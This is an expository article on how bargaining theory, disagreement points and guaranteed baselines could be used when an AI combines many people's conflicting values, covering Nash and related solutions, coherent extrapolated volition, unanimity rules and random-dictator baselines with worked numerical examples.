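# Disagreement points and guaranteed baselines as vetoes when AI combines people's values

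## Bargaining as a way to combine many people's values

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties who want different things might settle on one outcome, given what each would have without a deal. Economists built it for cases such as wage talks between an employer and a union. Some researchers have since applied it to deciding what an AI should do when it acts for many people whose values conflict. In these proposals, each person has a baseline below which the AI may not put them, and the AI looks for the best outcome that respects every baseline. Each person's baseline therefore blocks some outcomes, as a veto would, and the designer who sets the baselines decides how much each person can block.

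### Why an AI for many people needs a rule

The problem of combining values arises with as few as two parties. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands, and two nations that consider deploying one extremely powerful AI between them. Whoever builds the machine has to decide how much it should favour each side, because if the design doesn't address this, the machine's actions will still determine it.

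Even a developer with a perfect record of every user's preferences would still have to decide how to combine them. The developer could weight groups by size, weight them equally, look for consensus, put the worst-off first or draw lots. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each of these options as a different set of moral priorities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) asks what it means to align an AI to "the people" if their preferences differ.

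For a very powerful AI, the best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed as the thing such a machine should carry out. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one good sense Fred wants box B. Under CEV the AI would work this out for all of humanity and act on what the results agree on. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the AI protect people from destruction, which nearly everyone would want, and leave their pizza toppings alone. But a great deal hangs on "agree". Yudkowsky denied that it meant a majority vote: a weak, muddled preference of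 60 percent of humanity might give way to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. He also wanted the AI to be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to heed a "no". He offered no formula for weighing numbers against strength, though, and later in the same essay he demoted these rules to provisional features that the design might or might not include. CEV thus specifies whose wishes go in and how to correct them for ignorance, and leaves open how to combine them where they still conflict. (A later version, parliamentary CEV, fills the gap with a bargain among delegates.)

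### Adding up and voting

The oldest way to combine many people's values is to add them up. This method gives each person a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better, and chooses the outcome with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for a weighted sum of this kind. Its appeal is that strength of preference matters, so someone who would suffer terribly counts for more than someone who would be mildly pleased.

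Adding up people's utilities requires a common scale, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles their weight in the total without changing their preferences. A scale that looks sensible can still fail badly. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers the proposal to rescale every utility function to the same variance, a measure of how widely its numbers spread. He imagines Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one outcome and the bottom score to all the others, whereas ordinary people have many near-best and near-worst outcomes. Bob's scores vary so little that equalizing the variance stretches the gap between his top and bottom scores until he outweighs billions of people, whichever outcome he wants.

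Better units would solve the problem with Bob, but they would not guarantee anyone a minimum, because a large enough gain to other people would still justify any loss to one. If ninety-nine people each gain 1 and one person loses 90, the total rises by 9. Critch also objects that when people disagree about facts as well as goals, a sum with fixed weights is generally no longer efficient. Some other policy would serve one of them better without making the others worse off, as judged by each person's own beliefs and goals.

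Voting avoids the problem of units because it needs only each person's ranking of the outcomes, but it ignores how strong their preferences are. Cederborg gives an example that shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI follows the Condorcet criterion, a standard condition in voting theory under which an option wins if it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose also that 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice, other things equal, if the AI hurt the remaining 49 percent as much as possible. The AI would do it because a majority prefers it, even though that majority barely cares and the minority cares about almost nothing else.

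A bloc of half of humanity that agrees about everything is unlikely, but the example isolates what normally stops a majority from oppressing a minority. In ordinary politics, as Cederborg points out, nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of the population without harm or risk to themselves, and a majority with only a weak preference for persecution will not vote for it if it would mean civil war. Constitutions and courts also protect minorities. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the majority's wish at no risk to the majority, so the minority's only protection would be whatever the designers wrote into the rule for combining values.

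A similar problem arises when developers train today's language models partly on people's choices between two answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single comparison cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Each answer wins half the time in both cases, so no rule applied afterwards can recover the difference.

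With fair units, a sum would spare the 49 percent in Cederborg's example, but only as long as their suffering outweighed the majority's faint pleasure. Someone in the minority might reasonably want a guarantee that belongs to each person and doesn't depend on how many people are on the other side or how much they would enjoy themselves. Bargaining theory has such a guarantee built in.

### The bargaining problem

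The mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). He considered two people who could gain from working together in more than one way, and represented their situation as a set of points with one special point in it. Later writers extended the model to any number of parties. In the AI case, a party is anyone whose preferences and baseline are both part of the bargain.

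The feasible set contains every combination of utilities, one per party, that the parties could bring about together or that the AI could bring about on their behalf. The disagreement point is the list of utilities, one per party, that counts as the result if the parties reach no agreement. With n parties, it is d = (d₁, d₂, …, dₙ), where dᵢ is party i's baseline.

The feasible set also includes lotteries. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies and may agree to toss a coin. The theory also assumes that at least one feasible outcome is better for every party than disagreement. This assumption is mild for two people with goods to swap, but strong when the parties are all of humanity.

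Kıbrıs's main example is a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join, over the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the EU. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. The two sides can reach a new tariff only by unanimous agreement, whereas either of them can bring about the disagreement point alone, simply by refusing. From this asymmetry comes the condition of individual rationality, that no party ends up below its baseline:

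uᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every party i

where uᵢ is party i's utility in the chosen outcome. In a negotiation the parties enforce this themselves, since nobody has reason to sign a deal that is worse than no deal. The condition is closely bound up with the rest of Nash's theory. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that it can replace the requirement of efficiency in Nash's derivation and lead to the same answer. Plain adding fails it, as Kıbrıs notes, because the disagreement point appears nowhere in the sum.

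In this model, two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point have the same solution, however else they differ. Critics have objected to this. If one party stole the goods under negotiation, or was promised them, that fact can affect the result only through the utilities or the disagreement point.

### Three solutions

Individual rationality usually leaves many outcomes standing, and a solution is a rule that selects one of them. Three solutions matter most here.

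- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their baselines, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), among the outcomes that satisfy individual rationality.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from each party's best case, bᵢ, the most that party i could get while everyone stays at or above their baselines. It is the efficient outcome at which the fraction (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for every party.
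- The egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest of the gains uᵢ − dᵢ. In ordinary two-party cases this makes the gains equal.

Multiplying people's gains, unlike adding them, favours balance. Gains of 9 and 1 have the same sum as gains of 5 and 5, but the first pair has a product of 9 and the second has a product of 25.

Nash justified maximizing the product by proving that it is the only solution that meets four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, parties in identical positions must get identical results, rescaling a party's utility must not change the outcome, and removing unchosen outcomes from the feasible set must not change which one is chosen. The last condition is the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with another: if the feasible set grows while the other parties' best cases stay the same, the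 remaining party must not lose. The Nash solution can violate this condition. The egalitarian solution meets a stronger one, that no party ever loses when the feasible set grows, but it requires comparing one person's gain with another's, which brings back the problem of units.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates the differences with a pie divided between two parties, here called Ana and Ben. Ana gets a share x, and her utility equals that share. Ben gets the remaining 1 − x, and his utility is √(1 − x), so his first slices matter most to him and he would rather have half the pie for certain than toss a coin for all of it. The disagreement point is (0, 0).

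For the Nash solution, maximize x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

√(1 − x) − x / (2√(1 − x)) = 0

and multiplying through by 2√(1 − x) turns this into 2(1 − x) = x, so x = 2/3. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, note that either party could at best have the whole pie, which is worth 1 to each of them. The fractions are then equal when x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, and x = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The egalitarian solution is the same here because the two best cases are the same.

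The table also includes the plain sum for comparison. The last column shows Ana's share when her utility is rewritten as 2x, which doesn't change her preferences.

| Rule | Ana's share x | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Ana's share with utility 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.750 | 0.750, 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.390 |

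The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not change when one person's utility is rescaled. Their advantage over adding utilities is that a designer can use either without a common scale for human welfare. However, temperament affects the split under both. If Ben's utility were 1 − x, both solutions would halve the pie. His caution reduces his share by a sixth of the pie under Nash and by about an eighth under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

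### Actual and stipulated disagreement

Whether Ben has a complaint depends on whether a bargaining solution is meant to describe what people would agree to or prescribe what they should get. Nash meant his solution to describe what rational negotiators would agree on, and a nervous negotiator can be expected to settle for less. As Kıbrıs explains, a solution can also be read as a prescription, like one an arbitrator gives the parties. An AI that combines people's values is in the arbitrator's position, so someone would have to justify giving cautious people less.

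The disagreement point changes in the same way. In a real negotiation, it is what happens if someone walks out. The candidate country stays outside the EU and keeps its tariff. If Critch's two nations cannot agree on a shared AI, they build separate ones, in haste and in competition with each other. Negotiators may try to change these outcomes before the talks begin, but the outcomes are still facts that negotiators can get right or wrong.

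*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives a small example, a prompt for what it calls virtual bargaining. The prompt instructs a language model to list everyone with a stake in a situation, list the possible actions, and simulate the negotiation these people would hold as rational actors seeking mutual benefit. The model must treat all of them as present, even if the story places them elsewhere. The real people may never learn about the negotiation and cannot refuse the deal. If the simulated talks break down, that has no consequences of its own.

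Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, faced this difficulty when they asked how a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should act. They treated the theories as the bargaining parties. Because theories bargain only metaphorically, they saw no obvious fact about what would happen if bargaining failed. They concluded that the task is to select a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory answers. Their candidates included the worst available result for each theory, a lottery over which theory decides, and doing nothing.

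Unlike theories, people can protest, go to court or build a rival machine, so there are facts about what they would do without an agreement. But the AI's calculation includes those facts only if a designer puts them there, and the designer could enter different numbers instead. Even the (0, 0) in the pie example was a choice, since a pie and two utility functions don't imply that both parties get nothing without a deal. Garrido-Merchán describes the fallback as something a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit".

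## How a guaranteed baseline works as a veto

Individual rationality gives Ana a veto over outcomes that everyone else wants. If her baseline is 6, the AI must reject any outcome that would leave her with 5, however much the others would gain.

Party i blocks every outcome whose utility to it, uᵢ, is below its baseline, dᵢ. The permitted set consists of the feasible outcomes that no party blocks. Raising a baseline or adding a party can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A party blocks nothing if its baseline is at the level of its worst feasible outcome, but if its baseline is at the level of its best, it blocks every outcome it values less and is in effect a dictator.

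A baseline vetoes outcomes automatically, without anyone having to object. A permanent member of the UN Security Council, by contrast, decides each time whether to use its veto, and can offer to hold it back in return for a favour. Ana has no need to trade her veto away, because her utility already covers everything she cares about. An outcome that harms her in one way and compensates her in another falls below her baseline only if she is worse off overall. Her veto also has the same force whether she is one of three parties or one of eight billion, whereas under a proportional veto a group's power to block depends on its size.

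A baseline blocks some outcomes, and in the Nash solution and many others it also affects which of the permitted outcomes the AI chooses. This leverage can benefit a party that was never at risk of falling below its baseline.

### When guarantees conflict

Suppose the AI has two options. Option A gives Ana 2 and Ben 10, and option B gives Ana 4 and Ben 6. If Ana's guaranteed baseline is 3 and Ben's is 7, hers rules out A and his rules out B. The AI could meet either baseline alone, but not both.

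If the AI tosses a fair coin between A and B, the expected utilities are (3, 8), so both baselines hold again in expectation. Once the coin lands, however, either Ana has 2 or Ben has 6, and one of them is below the promised level. The coin toss is acceptable under bargaining theory, which normally uses expected utilities. A designer who wants to guarantee people's actual outcomes, not just their prospects, would have to reject it.

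A divisible total, such as a sum of money or a stock of computing power, shows the general limit. Let the total be C, let there be n parties, and let each party's utility equal its share. The AI can honour every guarantee only if

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ C

If the baselines sum to exactly C, each party gets its baseline and nothing is left to bargain over. If they sum to more than C, the permitted set is empty, and individual rationality doesn't determine who should get less than their baseline.

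Nash's model avoids this problem because the disagreement point is feasible. When all the baselines describe one situation that the AI can bring about, that situation satisfies every guarantee at once. A designer who collects baselines separately, for example by asking each person what they are owed, can't be sure that any feasible outcome satisfies them all.

### Leverage in a divisible total

Now suppose the baselines sum to less than C. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains xᵢ − dᵢ, where xᵢ is party i's share. The gains always add up to the same amount, C minus the sum of the baselines. If two parties have unequal gains, moving a little from the larger gain to the smaller raises the product, so the product is highest when all the gains are equal. Each party's share is then

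xᵢ = dᵢ + (C − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)) / n

Each party gets its baseline plus an equal share of the remainder. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same division here, because each party could gain at most the whole remainder.

If party i's baseline rises by 1, the remainder falls by 1 and everyone's part of it falls by 1/n. Party i therefore gains 1 − 1/n, and each of the others loses 1/n. With two parties, party i keeps half of the increase. With a million parties, it keeps almost all of the increase and each of the others loses a millionth of a unit, so everyone has a strong reason to argue for a higher baseline of their own and hardly any reason to resist anyone else's. But if all the baselines rise by 1 together, nobody's share changes and the remainder shrinks by n. If this continues, the guarantees eventually exceed the total.

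A designer can protect people without giving them this leverage by using the baselines only as floors. The AI then rules out any outcome that puts someone below their baseline, but measures everyone's gains from some other point, such as zero. The table compares the two methods for a total of 100 and four parties. Ana's baseline varies, and the other three parties' baselines are 0.

| Ana's baseline | Ana's share, gains measured from baselines | Each other party's share | Ana's share, baseline as floor only | Each other party's share |
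|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 13.3 |

The row for a baseline of 20 shows the effect of leverage alone. An equal division would have given Ana 25 anyway, so a floor of 20 makes no difference, but using 20 as her disagreement point brings her another 15.

Economists have disagreed about which method describes real negotiations. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) discusses 1989 work by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who defended the floor method with experiments and a model of alternating offers. Their argument depends on which threats are credible. A worker whose employer offers 25 cannot credibly threaten to leave for a job that pays 20, so the other job should not improve the offer. It matters only if the employer offers less than 20. Strike pay, or whatever else the worker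 lives on while talks are stalled, is different because it affects how long the worker can hold out. Binmore and his colleagues called what the worker gets during the stalled talks the impasse point, and the other job an outside option.

If a designer sets a baseline to protect people, a floor already does that, and the additional leverage needs its own justification. One possible justification is that someone who brings more to a joint project could have a claim to more of the proceeds, but the principle that nobody should end up worse off than the baseline doesn't support that claim.

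A designer who sets floors must still choose a starting point, because a product of gains has to be measured from somewhere. Ray and Vohra note that if the floors are the only reference point and the rule multiplies raw utilities, it violates Nash's condition about rescaling. That condition covers adding a constant to someone's utility as well as multiplying it by one, and adding 10 to all of Ana's numbers would change which product is largest.

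### Changing the choice without blocking anything

Leverage can reverse the decision between the two options from before, A (2, 10) and B (4, 6). If we leave lotteries out for now and set the baselines at (0, 0), the product of gains is 20 for A and 24 for B, so the Nash solution is B.

If Ana's baseline is then lowered by 10,000 and Ben's by 2, the gains from A become 10,002 and 12, with a product of 120,024. The gains from B become 10,004 and 8, with a product of 80,032. The Nash solution is now A. Both options lie above both baselines before and after the change, so nobody has blocked either one, and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

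The reversal happens because the product depends on the proportional change in each person's gain. Measured from zero, moving from A to B doubles Ana's gain and cuts Ben's by 40 percent, so the product rises. Measured from the lower baselines, the same move increases Ana's gain by about 0.02 percent and still cuts Ben's by a third, so the product falls. Ana's lower baseline causes the whole reversal. Lowering it by more than 1, with Ben's left at 0, makes A win, whereas lowering only Ben's baseline would strengthen the case for B.

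Numbers like these could come from a disagreement point that is a global disaster. Suppose Ana cares about suffering everywhere and Ben cares mainly about his own town. The disaster would be thousands of units worse for Ana and only slightly worse for Ben. Because Ana has far more to lose from disagreement, she has almost no influence over the choice between A and B.

Allowing lotteries makes the first result less extreme but doesn't change the second. With baselines of (0, 0), the best lottery selects B with a probability of three quarters, which gives expected utilities of (3.5, 7) and a product of 24.5. With the lowered baselines, the Nash solution is still A for certain.

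A sum of utilities in fixed units, by contrast, favours A wherever the baselines are, because A totals 12 and B totals 10. A floor for Ana would change the result only if the designer set it above 2, the utility A already gives her. A floor of 3, for example, removes A and leaves B.

But some sums do create leverage, because their baselines are more than floors. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) proposes a bargaining rule that first removes the outcomes below anyone's baseline, then adds up each party's gain as a fraction of that party's largest possible gain. With the original baselines, A scores 2/4 + 10/10 = 1.5 and B scores 4/4 + 6/10 = 1.6. With the lowered ones, A scores about 2.0 and B about 1.67. The choice switches from B to A, as it does under Nash, because a party's baseline also determines how much each unit of its utility counts in the sum.

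Some researchers have also proposed raising the baselines in ordinary bargaining. Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, argue that a rational party should not accept less than it would get from the efficient agreement that is worst for it, even if its fallback without a deal is lower. With A, B and lotteries between them available, this sets the baselines at 2 for Ana and 6 for Ben. These baselines block none of the efficient agreements, so they affect the outcome only through leverage. Maximizing the product of gains from (2, 6) gives an even chance of A and B, with expected utilities of (3, 8) instead of (3.5, 7), so Ana loses half a unit and Ben gains one.

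### Filtering the options and starting the negotiation

A baseline can do two jobs, and a design can use a different baseline for each. In his criticism of proposals based on CEV, Cederborg distinguishes the Pareto baseline from the negotiation baseline. The Pareto baseline filters the options by determining which outcomes count as improvements for everyone. Negotiation over the remaining outcomes then starts from the negotiation baseline.

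A variant of parliamentary CEV suggested by the researcher known as davidad has both a filter and a separate starting point for negotiation. The filter removes any outcome that leaves someone worse off than they would be without a superintelligent AI. Negotiation starts from a lottery over which delegate decides. The winner could choose only from the outcomes that pass the filter, so even a fanatic who won could not make anyone worse off than without the AI.

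With the Nash solution, a design of this kind would

maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), subject to uᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every party i

where fᵢ is the level below which the filter does not let party i fall, and dᵢ is the level from which the rule measures party i's gains. If the two levels are equal for everyone, this is the ordinary Nash solution. Setting every dᵢ to 0 and Ana's fᵢ to 20 in the four-party example gives everyone 25. Setting both of Ana's levels to 20 gives her 40. The guarantee is identical in the two designs, so someone who examined only the guarantees would not see the difference.

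The filter and the negotiation baseline also fail in different ways. If the filter is too low, the AI may choose an outcome that someone has good reason to fear. Changing the negotiation baseline can make that outcome less likely, but the AI may still choose it unless the new baseline also blocks it. If the filter is too high, it can rule out every option. A badly chosen negotiation baseline may keep everyone at or above the filter's minimum but still give most of the benefits to a few people.

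A group, such as a nation or a trade union, can also have something to fall back on. In Ray and Vohra's model, a group blocks an outcome if it could make all its members better off by acting alone. They prove that, under their conditions, a group's fallback can only rule out outcomes. The rule never subtracts it from the members' utilities, although it does subtract an individual's disagreement payoff. The result depends on a condition they introduce about what happens to a choice between two outcomes when everyone's payoffs grow and the threats stay the same.

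### Who pays for a higher baseline

When Ana's baseline rises in the divisible total, everyone else loses the same amount, but this equal loss is specific to the example. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) studies what happens in general when one baseline rises and nothing else changes. Under the best-known solutions, the holder's payoff rises too. Thomson also found that the holder is not always the only one who gains.

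Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, shows that when one of three or more parties gets a higher baseline, someone else can also gain under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but not under the egalitarian one. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have two options, X with utilities (2, 6, 3) and Y with utilities (4, 2, 4). With baselines of 0, the products of their gains over baseline are 36 for X and 32 for Y, so the Nash solution is X. If Ana's baseline rises to 1, the products become 18 and 24, and the solution is Y. Ana gains 2, Cara gains 1 because she also prefers Y, and Ben loses 4.

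Cara can gain even if her own baseline falls. If Ana's baseline rises to 1 and Cara's falls to −1, the products are 24 for X and 30 for Y, so Cara still does better than before. Bossert calls this kind of result a transfer paradox. In a population with large blocs of like-minded people, raising one person's baseline may therefore strengthen that person's whole bloc at the expense of people who want something else.

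Bossert's remedy requires that when bargaining power moves from one party to another, no bystander gains more than the winner or loses more than the loser. Together with individual rationality, continuity and a weak form of efficiency, this requirement leaves only the egalitarian solution. Raising one party's baseline then lowers every other party's payoff by the same amount. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterizes weighted versions of the same solution using a related requirement, that each party's payoff must fall whenever another party's baseline rises. Both approaches make it predictable who loses when a baseline rises, but the designer must compare one person's gains with another's, which the Nash solution was meant to avoid.

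### Why vetoes alone permit doing nothing

A rule can respect every baseline by always choosing the disagreement point, so something else has to push the AI towards an outcome that improves on it. Roth showed that little more is needed. His theorem replacing efficiency with individual rationality uses a strict form of that condition, which requires every party to end up above its baseline.

A condition about each party separately can rule out waste. To see why, suppose that both baselines are 0 and a rule chooses (2, 3) although (4, 3) is feasible. Suppose also that parties can always throw utility away, so anything worse than a feasible outcome is feasible too. Now halve all of Ana's utilities.

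- Since rescaling must not change which outcome the rule selects, it now has to choose (1, 3).
- But the halved set still contains (2, 3), which is where (4, 3) has moved, and it contains nothing that was not in the original set. Since removing unchosen outcomes must not change the choice, the rule has to choose (2, 3).

The rule cannot do both, so it could not have chosen the wasteful outcome. The argument works only if Ana's payoff is above 0, because half of 0 is still 0.

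Roth's theorem uses the strict condition, uᵢ > dᵢ, because under the ordinary condition, uᵢ ≥ dᵢ, a rule that always leaves everyone at the disagreement point satisfies all the other requirements. Roth notes in a footnote that the theorem also holds under the ordinary condition if one excludes that rule. So a designer who gives everyone a veto must also require the rule to improve on disagreement, which is possible only if some feasible outcome is better than disagreement for every party.

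### Unanimity and the status quo

The unanimity rule in political economy also protects each member at the risk of deadlock. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose for a group without knowing which side of future votes they would be on. An introduction to Buchanan's work by Essential Scholars (2023) explains that unanimity is attractive because it gives every member a veto, so the group can never make a decision that harms a member's interests. If people vote for whatever they prefer, requiring a unanimous vote to replace the status quo is equivalent to requiring individual rationality with the status quo as the disagreement point.

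Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* illustrates the protection with an oil pool under land that belongs to many owners. Each owner's drilling leaves less for the others, so all of them might welcome a collective limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may prefer limits that suit older equipment. An owner with more modern equipment than most therefore has reason to worry, and only a rule requiring every owner's consent removes that worry completely.

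They did not expect a unanimity rule to block every change, because people who gain from a change can pay those who would lose. Their example is a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours. Everyone could consent to a scheme that taxes the neighbours to subsidize the factory's smoke-abatement equipment. Who pays depends on the baseline. Here the neighbours pay because the smoke is already there. If the baseline were clean air, the factory would have to pay them for permission to pollute.

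Few governments use unanimity, and Buchanan and Tullock's explanation was the time and effort needed to reach agreement. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that a rational person would always support the rule if the time and effort were negligible, and that both rise quickly as more people have to agree. In the next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they add that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if time and effort were the only consideration. An AI that could work out the terms of a deal without years of haggling would weaken their main reason for accepting majority rule.

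It would not remove the other drawback of a universal veto, which an essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) points out: every act in the protected area is forbidden unless everybody allows it. A country's constitution can keep that area small by requiring unanimity on a few matters and leaving people free to do as they like about the rest. But when an AI's choice settles the whole future, the area includes everything, and each person's baseline can count against anything that affects how they rate that future.

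The political scientist Douglas Rae attacked the ideal of unanimity more directly in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible in political decisions. If people disagree about a change, leaving things as they are is also a decision, made against the will of those who wanted the change. A veto therefore protects people from new harms but leaves them exposed to existing ones. In a footnote, Rae remarks that the principle entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat unless he chooses to part with it, even if your sick child needs food.

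When a bargain splits a divisible total, each party gets its baseline plus an equal part of the remainder, so the gap between two parties' shares equals the gap between their baselines. Suppose Ana starts with 60 and three other people start with 10 each. If the AI raises the total from 90 to 100, Ana gets 62.5 and the others get 12.5 each. If it raises the total to 1,000, Ana gets 287.5 and the others get 237.5 each. She is still 50 ahead, although the ratio has fallen from six to one to about 1.2 to one. If the starting amounts served only as floors and everyone's gains counted from zero, a total of 1,000 would give each person 250. Rae's objection therefore has the most force when there is little new wealth to share. As the total grows, the objection weakens much faster if the baselines are floors than if they are disagreement points.

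Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, defend Buchanan against critics of this kind. They separate two complaints that critics often conflate. One is that the rule treats alternatives unequally. Under a two-thirds rule with five voters, for example, two supporters are enough to keep the status quo but not to pass a new proposal. The other is that the rule treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose it on the rest. Munger and Vanberg take the challenge seriously, but they reply that anyone who rejects the privileged position of the status quo must offer another measure of which arrangements are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such measure exists apart from people's agreement.

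The designer of an AI cannot easily use this defence. As Munger and Vanberg explain, Buchanan denied that outside experts can know what would make someone else better off. An expert can propose a deal with a payment, but the only test of whether it benefits the person is whether they actually accept it. An AI that calculates what people would agree to, and then acts on the result, skips that test. Its designer also has to choose a number for each person's baseline, even if that number represents the status quo.

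## A random chance of control as the baseline

A designer can give every party a baseline by supposing that, if the parties fail to agree, a lottery will pick one of them to decide everything. This random-dictator baseline comes from moral philosophy, where it was meant to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else. Yudkowsky later adopted it for CEV, where it gives extra influence to people who want to harm others, and this influence grows with the severity of the harm they want.

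### From moral theories to people

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked how a person should act without knowing which moral theory is true. He suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom, who had been working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, described the parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

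With ordinary voting, a theory with 51 percent of the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes, so the person never has to act on an unpopular option that won by chance. Bostrom's example is someone who gives 90 percent probability to egoism, on which only their own interests count, and 10 percent to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. He expected this person to live mostly selfishly but perhaps donate some income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates care most about that issue and would give up influence on other issues to get their way on it.

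In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the metaphor into a proposal and called the imagined lottery proportional chances voting. They illustrate it with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 think only human welfare matters and prefer the pie. Another 30 also count pigs but not clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and each group wants to keep the meals it objects to out of the lottery.

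Yudkowsky's Arbital page on CEV applied Bostrom's parliamentary model to people, giving each living person a delegate who represents their extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky wanted a vegan to be able to trust CEV to protect animals without having to seize control of it. Under this model, a small group that cares a great deal about one issue can use most of its influence on it, and Yudkowsky doubted that many people would care much about the other side.

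### How the lottery becomes a baseline

Suppose there are n delegates with one vote each.

1. Without a deal, each delegate votes for the outcome that its own person likes best.
2. Because the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, they treat each person's favourite as having a 1/n chance of winning, or more if several people share it.
3. A delegate therefore values the failure of negotiations at the average of what its person would get from all n favourites.
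4. The delegate accepts a deal only if it is at least as good as that average.

If xⱼ is person j's favourite outcome, person i's baseline is

dᵢ = (uᵢ(x₁) + uᵢ(x₂) + … + uᵢ(xₙ)) / n

For example, say Ana, Ben and Cara each get 9 from their own favourite and 0 from the other two, so each has a baseline of 3. There are also two other options, one worth 8 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 0 to Cara, and one worth 6 to each of them. Under majority rule, Ana and Ben would choose the first. In the imagined lottery, Cara's vote for her own favourite would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, so if Ana and Ben both voted for the first option, each would expect only two thirds of 8, or about 5.3. They do better by agreeing with Cara on the option worth 6 to each.

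Under the deal, each delegate has to pledge its vote on condition that the others keep their pledges. If Ben's and Cara's delegates were going to vote for the compromise whatever Ana's delegate did, hers could vote for her own favourite and expect 7 (a third of 9 plus two thirds of 6), which is more than the 6 she gets from the compromise.

The delegates also have to behave as if the lottery were real. Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but whoever invents an imaginary one can stipulate that its members don't. That stipulation is more awkward in CEV, because a delegate who knew everything the AI knew would know that no lottery will take place. The rules therefore have to require delegates to bargain as if one would.

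Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered the same lottery as a disagreement point for moral theories and identified a gap in its definition. If the winning theory ranks several options equal first, the definition doesn't specify which of them is chosen. The same gap could matter a great deal when the lottery is among people. Someone who cares only about their own life may be indifferent between a future in which strangers flourish and one in which strangers starve, so everyone else's baseline depends on which future the designer assumes that person would pick.

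### A fair share for everyone

This baseline is attractive when nobody wants to harm anyone else. Suppose there are n people, and let 0 stand for getting nothing you want and 1 for your best outcome. Your 1/n chance of control contributes 1/n to your baseline. If other people's favourite outcomes are never worse than 0 for you, their chances of control can't lower it, so your baseline is at least 1/n.

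In economics, *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005) studies this guarantee for groups whose members either like or dislike each possible outcome, and whose decision can be a lottery or a division of time. A member's utility is the probability, or the share of time, that goes to outcomes they like. In a group of n people, the guarantee requires this to be at least 1/n for each member. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) describes the guarantee as each person owning an equal share of the power to decide. One of its examples is a club scheduling meetings around its members' commitments. In a club of ten, each member should be able to attend at least one meeting in ten, even if the other nine would all prefer a time when that member is busy.

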